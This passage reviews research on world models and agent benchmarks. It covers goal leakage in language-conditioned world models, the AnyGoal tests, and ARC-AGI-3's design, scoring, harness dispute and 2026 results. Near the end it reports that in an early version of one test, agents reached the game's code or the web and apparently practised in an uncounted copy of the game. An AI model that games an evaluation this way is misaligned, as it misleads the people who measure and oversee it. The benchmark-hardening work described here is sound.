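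The second probe avoids this difficulty by giving the model an ordinary instruction that is false. For example, if the red block is below the blue one, the instruction says "left of". A push has the same effect whatever the instruction is, so a model that predicts effects should not change its answer. In 256 scenes, the predicted points matched the false instruction 94.5% of the time and the true scene 2.3% of the time. Both figures come from a single trained model, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance in the choice of scenes.

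A probe that finds no leak might be unable to detect one. Wang and colleagues therefore built a model that was certain to leak and ran the counterfactual probe on it. They measured how closely the predicted movement lined up with the direction in the false instruction, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. The leaky model scored 0.97, and a model that never received the goal scored 0.03.

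### When the leak occurs

Wang and colleagues claim that this kind of leak occurs when the instruction names the quantity being scored, no matter how useful the model's other inputs are. They tested the claim in two environments that other researchers built.

In BabyAI, a simple grid world, instructions can include phrases such as "on your left", and the test was to identify which side the object was on. The model always gave the side stated in the instruction, even when the instruction was false. A model that received only the observations scored 0.86, so the side was fairly easy to work out from them, but the instruction was an even easier source.

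Language-Table is a simulation of pushing blocks around a table. Its instructions, such as "push the blue cube towards the red moon", name the objects but not the direction, which depends on where the objects are. Here the counterfactual probe detected essentially no leak. When the researchers added a word for the direction to the instruction, the probe's score rose to 0.17.

That rise supports the claim, but it is small compared with the deliberately leaky model's 0.97. The blocks moved very little at each step, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the measurement weak. Most of the evidence that the instruction has to contain the answer therefore comes from the tabletop and BabyAI.

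Another possible explanation was that the model relied on the instruction only when its other inputs were poor. To test this, the researchers gradually weakened the information about the push until the model received none. On the tabletop, the leak was almost total with full information (0.975) and hardly changed without it (0.986). In Language-Table, weakening the information did not increase the leak either. Better information about actions therefore probably would not have stopped the model from copying.

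### Keeping the goal out of the predictions

A world model doesn't need the goal to predict what an action will do. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the instruction from the model's input and gave it only to a separate planner, which compares the model's predictions with the goal. They also trained the model to locate the two objects in the current picture.

The repaired model scored 0.88 with or without the instruction. The two scores match because the model never receives the instruction, so the meaningful result is that the score is still high. Training the model to locate the objects was not enough by itself. A version that had this training but still received the instruction fell from 0.93 to 0.62 when the researchers withheld it.

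The repaired model's score fell to 0.42 when every other object in the scene was a duplicate. Wang and colleagues also found that a related model, trained on scenes with two duplicates, dropped to about chance on scenes with more or fewer, even the easier ones with none, so it had learned to read relations only in the kind of scene it was trained on.

Better perception did not lead to better planning. In a further test, a planner used each model to choose a series of pushes to move the object into the required position.

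| World model used by the planner | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Exact simulation of the tabletop | 71–79% |
| Model that never receives the goal | 30% |
| Repaired model | 29% |
| Model trained with the goal, but not given it while planning | 14% |
| Model given the goal while planning | 3% |
| No model: random pushes | 5–6% |

The model that received the goal while planning was useless, probably because it predicted success whatever the planner proposed. If the model predicts that every push will put the red block to the left of the blue one, the planner has no reason to prefer any particular push. Removing the goal fixed this, but the repaired model did no better than the simplest model without a goal, and both were far behind the exact simulation. Wang and colleagues attribute this to errors that build up over several steps, since the models had learned to predict only one step ahead.

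These were small models in a flat, artificial world. The researchers also wanted to test a published model but found none that fed language into its predictions and had publicly available weights. So they have shown that a common design can leak goal information, but not how many of the systems in use do. The probes are easy to repeat because they only require running a model with a blank instruction and a false one.

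### Models that learned from one goal

A goal can also influence a world model through the training data, even if the model never receives the goal as input. Researchers often train these models on recordings of an expert doing a task. In Push-T, for example, the expert pushes a T-shaped block into a target position, and moves towards the block whenever the two are far apart. A model can then predict the next frame from the current frame and the expert's usual behaviour, without using the action it was given.

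*AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan et al., 2026) shows that a world model trained only on recordings of an expert can have zero training error. If the expert always takes the action π(*s*) in state *s*, the recordings contain only the results of those actions. A model that predicts the result of π(*s*) whatever action *a* it receives will match every recording, but it is useless to a planner considering any other action.

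AnyGoal tests models on goals they have not trained for. It has four base tasks and eight variants with different goals. In one variant of Push-T, called Avoid-T, the agent must reach a corner without touching the block. The physics is the same, and the model has seen these kinds of positions and actions in training. Only the combinations are unusual, such as moving away from the block.

The table gives planning success on two of the base tasks and three variants. In Stack-T, the agent must put the block on top of the target shape but facing the opposite way. In Extract-Peg, it must pull out a peg instead of inserting it.

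| Model | Push-T (trained) | Avoid-T | Stack-T | Insert-Peg (trained) | Extract-Peg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 84.7% | 27.3% | 46.0% | 26.7% | 6.0% |
| Sensorimotor World Model | 84.7% | 85.3% | 32.0% | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| DINO-WM | 74.0% | 11.3% | 40.7% | 35.3% | 11.3% |
| DriftWorld | 43.3% | 0.0% | 19.3% | 63.3% | 18.7% |
| Model given exact positions | 92.7% | 100.0% | 70.7% | 74.0% | 16.7% |

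LeWorldModel and the Sensorimotor World Model performed equally well on the original Push-T task, but only the Sensorimotor World Model could still plan when the goal was to avoid the block. This may be because its training includes inferring which action led from one frame to the next, which should make actions harder to ignore. Its success rate still fell by more than half on Stack-T.

The model in the last row receives the exact positions of everything instead of a picture. It solved Avoid-T every time, so moving around the block was not hard to predict, and the other models' trouble there probably came from how they represented the picture. Its performance still dropped a lot on Stack-T and Extract-Peg, where the agent has to handle an object in a new way and the model's predictions of contact were no longer reliable.

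Nam and colleagues also tested directly whether LeWorldModel ignored its actions. They kept the state the same, replaced the recorded action with others, and measured how much the prediction changed. The prediction changed less when the expert nearly always did the same thing, such as when the expert was far from the block in Push-T. This fits the idea that the model had partly learned the expert's habits, although a small change in the prediction may also be correct.

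New goals were not always harder. DINO-WM succeeded 60.0% of the time on the original task, which involved moving a cube, and 88.7% of the time on a variant in which the robot arm only had to move through the air. On the cube task, the model with exact positions succeeded 30.0% of the time, compared with 72.7% for the Sensorimotor World Model, which worked from pictures. Success must therefore have depended on more than how much the model knew about the scene. Nam and colleagues suggest that some ways of representing a scene make it easier for the planner to judge how close it is to the goal.

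## ARC-AGI-3: an agent test that hides its goals

An agent in AutumnBench is told the goal once the test phase begins, but an agent in ARC-AGI-3 is never told it. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that produces reasoning tests, launched ARC-AGI-3, a collection of 135 puzzle games, in March 2026. In each game, the agent has to work out what its actions do and what counts as winning, and then win.

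*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's technical report on the benchmark, describes games played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the agent can press up to five keys, undo its last action or select a cell. Nothing changes until it acts, so quick reactions don't matter. Each game has several levels, starting with an easy tutorial, and later levels require the player to combine what earlier ones taught. A language model gets a prompt saying that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, with no hint of what winning involves.

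### Closing off cues and luck

The designers tried to block many of the shortcuts that had undermined earlier tests.

| Possible shortcut | What the designers did |
|---|---|
| Words, symbols and conventions | Used no letters, numbers, recognisable pictures or colour codes such as green for "go" |
| Descriptive names | Withheld them and gave each game a four-character code, such as ls20 |
| Lucky moves | Required levels after the tutorial to remain unbeaten in a million steps of random play |
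| Memorised games | Kept 110 of the 135 games private |
| One trick for a whole game | Gave every game several mechanics, such as a key that rotates an object |
| One trick for many games | Checked whether one short program could solve two games, a sign that they were too similar |

The designers also mapped the states a player could reach in each level and estimated how often random play would win, with a limit of 1 win in 10,000. The first level of ls20 exceeds that limit, at 1 in 355, but they accept some lucky wins in tutorials. The limit controls luck much more strictly than AutumnBench did.

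The private games form two sets of 55. The foundation uses the semi-private set to test commercial models through their companies' servers, which carries a small risk of a leak. It reserves the fully private set for its own competition. The 25 public games are easier and serve only as a demonstration. The foundation published a program that scores 100% on all 25 by replaying recorded human moves, to show how little a score on them means. Like the fixed-route agent on the five-by-five grid, the program would fail as soon as the game changed.

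The score depends on how many actions an agent needs. If people need *h* actions to complete a level and the agent needs *a*, its score for that level is (*h*/*a*)², with a cap so that one very fast level can't distort the total. An agent that takes twice as many actions as people gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. The foundation stops a run at five times the human action count, when finishing the level would score only 4%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level is worth one fifteenth of the total and the last a third.

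The human baseline is a demanding standard. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation could include a game if at least two of them completed every level. This is what it means when it says that humans can solve 100% of the games. The baseline for each level is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it, so those who got stuck don't affect it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

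### Targets that stay in view

Some goal cues remain. In the public game ft09, the agent clicks on tiles to change their colours. Small patterned tiles show which of their neighbours must match a reference colour and which must differ from it (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026, *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*). The pattern therefore specifies the goal, but the agent has to work this out for itself.

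Setting a goal is one of the four abilities ARC-AGI-3 measures, along with exploring, modelling the game and planning. The designers expect agents to use cues in the environment to decide what to aim for, so the pattern isn't the leak it would be in a test that claimed to give no information about the goal. The pattern is also of little use to an agent that hasn't discovered what clicking does.

People rely on such cues too. Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) recorded 64 people thinking aloud while they played the public games for *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*. One player of the maze-like game tu93 identified a green endpoint as the goal within the first 14 actions but did not reach it until after action 23. Across all the games, players correctly recognised 4.0% of mechanics before encountering them in play, compared with 7.3% to 11.3% for language-model agents with specialised harnesses.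 The models could have done better because their training covered many other video games, or because it included these particular games.

### Searching without knowing the goal

The foundation had released six preview games in the summer of 2025, three of them private. At the time, agents were ranked by how many levels they completed, and the number of actions they took mattered only for breaking ties. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) showed how far an agent could get under these rules without working out any goals.

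Their program used no language model and did no training. It divided each picture into blocks of colour and ignored the status bar. It mapped each distinct picture as a separate state and recorded which state each action led to. When it had tried all the promising actions in one state, it took the shortest known route to a state where some were still untested. Eventually, one of these actions would complete the level.

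With 4,000 actions per game, the program completed 10 levels across the three private games. A random agent completed 6, and the best language-model entry, built on GPT-4.1, completed 5. In full eight-hour runs, the program completed a median of 30 of the 52 levels across all six games.

An agent that clicked at random among all 4,096 cells completed 3 levels of the public preview games. When it clicked at random among the visible objects instead, it completed at least 7. A check based on uniformly random actions can therefore underestimate how well an agent can do by blind trial and error.

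The program built a map of the states it had visited, which let it predict the result of any action it had already tried. But it had no representation of the goal, so completing a level in the preview was not evidence that an agent had inferred the goal. Its method also depended on the same action always having the same result, and it performed poorly in later levels with too many possible states. The scoring introduced at launch gives such a search almost no credit, because the search uses far more actions than a person would.

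### Winning a level on a false theory

When the full benchmark launched, the best of the four language models tested, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports lower scores for two later models, 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. It also examines 160 traces of these two models playing the public games.

Models most often failed by identifying what an action did but not what it was for. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to recreate a pattern shown in the corner. Opus 4.7 had identified both actions by its sixth step, but it never connected them to the pattern. Models also mistook games for existing ones. GPT-5.5 treated ls20 as *Breakout*, in which the player bounces a ball against bricks, and the models compared other games to *Tetris*, *Pong* and CoinRun.

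The third type was winning a level without understanding it. Opus 4.7 did this in ka59:

1. The first level had two characters, which the player could switch between, and two outlined targets.
2. Opus decided that clicking teleported the character it was controlling, which was wrong.
3. The level was short and forgiving, so Opus completed it in 37 actions anyway.
4. The second level required the player to match shapes and push objects. Opus now assumed that clicking on each target would fill it.
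5. It never recovered from this mistake, and its score for the game was 2.04%.

A player with the false theory could win the first level just like a player with the true one, so that level is non-distinguishing, like the training layouts on the five-by-five grid. Counting actions would not have exposed the mistake, because 37 actions looked like a competent win. The second level exposed it because it required something the false theory could not provide. This is a good reason to give later levels more weight.

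However, an agent that fails the second level may not have won the first by accident. In the game ar25, Opus understood by its fourth step that movements were mirrored, and it used this to win the first level. In the second level, it discovered that the mirror's axis could move, but then made up rules about punching holes.

These explanations rely on what the models wrote about their own play. For GPT-5.5, ARC Prize had to use a separate mode that prompted the model to describe its thinking, so its descriptions don't come from the runs that produced its official score.

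### A dispute about memory

In July 2026, OpenAI argued that the benchmark's harness was causing much of the confusion. The company's newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, officially scored only 7.8%, although it had beaten commercial games such as *Pokémon FireRed*. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only its moves and brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. The model therefore had to work out the game again at each turn, with less and less of its history available.

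OpenAI changed both settings so that the model kept its reasoning and the record was summarised instead of cut when it grew too long, which OpenAI calls compaction. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

The foundation kept its harness basic because builders who know the kind of game can put part of the solution into a harness, and the score then partly reflects their intelligence. Before the launch, it hired researchers to build harnesses using three public games and then tested the harnesses on the others. In a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a special harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. In another, it scored 0.0% either way.

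OpenAI's two settings are different because they contain no information about the games. Keeping an agent's reasoning preserves only what the agent has worked out for itself, so this is not a leak. The human testers could also remember their earlier reasoning. But the basic harness is still useful for comparing models from different companies under the same conditions, which may be reason enough to keep it.

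### GPT-6 Astra and later scores

In September 2026, the foundation tested GPT-6 Astra with both the standard harness and the provider adapter. The standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The provider adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores on the semi-private games of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the provider adapter. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) gives the results that the foundation released on 4 December.

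| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

Astra's 99.9% required both a better model and a harness that let it remember its reasoning. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) overstates the role of the software around the model. This adapter clearly mattered, since Astra scored at least 96.7% with it at every reasoning-effort setting, compared with 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard harness. But GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% with much the same memory features, even on the easier public games, and Astra scored about eight times as much as Sol in the standard harness.

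In an adapter run that scored 98.6%, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understood the mechanics, it usually played about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to keep separating people from AI systems even after those systems could solve the games.

In its notes, Astra invented a compact notation for each game to record where objects were, how they interacted and what it planned to do. In s5i5, a game with adjustable mechanisms, one plan read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are colours. Other notes listed each control's position and effect.

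In a separate test, Astra could also write and run code, using a harness called PRO-LONG. For tu93, a maze game with guards and moving patrols, it first wrote a program to find routes. It then added programs for combat and patrol movements, and another that compared its predictions with what happened in the game. This is good evidence that Astra had a predictive model of the game. The human testers had no such tools, so their results are not comparable with Astra's in this test.

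The foundation's annual competition provides a further check, because the winning systems are open source and can run offline. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won with 72.56%. The same team won the 2025 preview with 12.58%, on different games. According to the press release *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, the second team finished 1.40 points behind, so the result did not depend on one unusual system.

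### Does an agent need to write a simulator?

Since Astra wrote programs to model a game, it is natural to ask whether agents need to do this. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, tested this in July with four versions of a coding agent. Each version added a requirement to the one before:

- The text version had to keep a written description of how the game worked.
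- The executable version also had to maintain a program that simulated the game, and code for planning with it.
- The simplification version received regular prompts to replace special cases in its model with general rules.
- The verification version also received templates and checking programs. These replayed all its recorded actions in its simulator and checked that every cell of every resulting picture matched the real game.

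A simulator that passes the last check fits everything the agent has seen so far, but it may still be wrong about situations the agent has not encountered.

Rodionov tested two models at two levels of reasoning effort. Each model played all 25 public games once at each level, and the table gives the average scores out of 100.

| Model and effort | Text | Executable | Simplification | Verification |
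|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

The verification version always scored highest, but it used about two to three times as much computation as the text version. Requiring a simulator without the checks did not reliably help, and with GPT-5.5 it scored lower than the text version. A better model or more effort raised every version's score, often by more than the difference between versions.

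Some of the gaps could be due to chance. When Lehmann and Vahdati ran a different harness ten times on the same twenty games, its average score had a standard deviation of about 4 points. With GPT-5.5 at extra high effort, Rodionov's verification version scored 4.76 on a game where the text version scored 90.56. A single bad run like that lowers a version's average by more than 3 points.

Given these results, the failures in the 160 traces may have had as much to do with the test conditions as with the models' ability to form a theory. With extra high effort, the text version running the older GPT-5.4 scored 100 on both ar25 and cd82. Opus 4.7 had scored 0.15% and 0% on these games in the standard harness, and GPT-5.5 had misread them too. Rodionov's agent could run code, had a lasting workspace and could take up to 1,500 actions per level.

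In a follow-up, Rodionov ran slightly improved versions of the text and verification agents on GPT-5.6 Sol. At the maximum effort setting, the text version completed all 183 public levels with 10,111 actions, 41% fewer than the human baseline of 17,135. The verification version used 7,758 actions.

An agent can complete the public games without having to maintain a simulator, but this does not show that it had no world model. The instructions told it to write down how the game worked, and a written rule such as "this key turns the container" predicts what an action will do. It could also write short programs when useful and reuse them later in the same conversation. The agent may have made further predictions in its reasoning or internal activity. Rodionov tested only whether the agent had to keep its world model as a program.

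Rodionov also found leaks in an earlier version of the test software. An agent could find a game's real code, search the web, or practise in a second copy of the game, where its moves weren't counted. Such practice would have made the action count meaningless. In one case an agent clearly obtained information it was not supposed to have, and in another an agent apparently used a second copy. Before the comparison, Rodionov closed these routes, removed all mention of ARC, and blocked general web access.

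### What a nearly perfect score supports

Astra's efficiency is strong evidence that it isn't searching blindly. Rudakov and colleagues' program needed thousands of actions per game, while Astra typically needed about half as many actions as a person who completed the level. Every move counts toward its total, so an agent that has never seen a game could hardly do this dozens of times without predicting what its actions will do.

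This argument depends on the games being new to the model. ARC Prize says nobody can memorise them because the test set is hidden. That claim is slightly too strong for the semi-private games, which the foundation sends to a company's servers whenever it tests one of the company's models. The published results contain no evidence that OpenAI exploited this. The competition's fully private games are better protected, and the best score on them is 72.56%.

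Scores on the public games are much weaker evidence. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out after these games, so their training data may have included solutions or discussions of them. Hiding a game's name makes it harder to recognise, but a model could still recognise it from the picture. Developers can also unintentionally tune a harness to particular games. Lehmann and Vahdati had models build their own harnesses and revise them twice, using feedback from five public games. The average score rose by 8.4 points on those five games but by 2.8 on the other twenty, and the smaller gain could have been due to chance.

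A model may also be familiar with the format without having seen the test games. In two earlier benchmarks in the series, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, models received coloured grids as numbers and had to find the rule that turns one grid into another. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt didn't mention ARC or any colours, yet the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning. ARC uses those colours for those numbers, so the model had almost certainly seen ARC material in training.

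This does not show that Gemini had seen the private answers. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests another way training could have raised scores on the earlier tests. A company can have a model generate huge numbers of similar puzzles, check its own solutions and learn from the correct ones. If these puzzles cover most of the possibilities, even a private puzzle will resemble something the model has practised. The foundation believes this happened with both earlier tests, whether or not the companies intended it.

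The designers responded by making the private games of ARC-AGI-3 differ from the public ones. But a company could generate thousands of new games in the same format and train on them, and readers cannot tell from a high score alone whether it did. Such training would weaken the inference that Astra can learn other kinds of unfamiliar environment equally well, although its predictions about an unseen game would still be real.

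Familiarity with other games is a less serious objection when models are compared with people, who have it too. Liu and colleagues found that analogies to things outside the game appeared in 25.7% of successful human runs and 21.8% of successful model runs. One model understood ft09 by comparing it to *Lights Out*, a puzzle in which pressing a light also switches its neighbours. A similar analogy had misled GPT-5.5, which mistook ls20 for *Breakout*.

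Astra's notes support the claim that it works out the rules, but they don't prove that it used them to choose its moves. The notes are most informative in the standard harness, where the model has to write down anything it needs to remember. It reached 99.9% with the adapter, which lets it rely on private reasoning that the foundation cannot read. A tester could check whether the model uses its notes by changing one entry, such as the position of a control, and seeing whether its next move changes to match. Beckmann and colleagues did something similar when they altered the taxi network's internal record of its position.

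In Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, critics object that the record scores depended on heavily optimised prompts and that rival developers had no access to the adapter. The first objection doesn't fit ARC Prize's description of the adapter, which mentions only general memory features. The second is somewhat weaker now that Gemini 4 Argon has scored 97.5% with its own provider adapter.

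ARC Prize itself points out limits that are harder to dismiss. The games are small and closed, with fixed goals, and the same action in the same state always has the same result. An agent can therefore establish a rule with one or two experiments, whereas an environment with chance events would require many more. Each level also has only one way of winning, so even an agent that scores 100% does not meet the premise of Richens and colleagues' theorem, which requires success at many different goals in the same environment.
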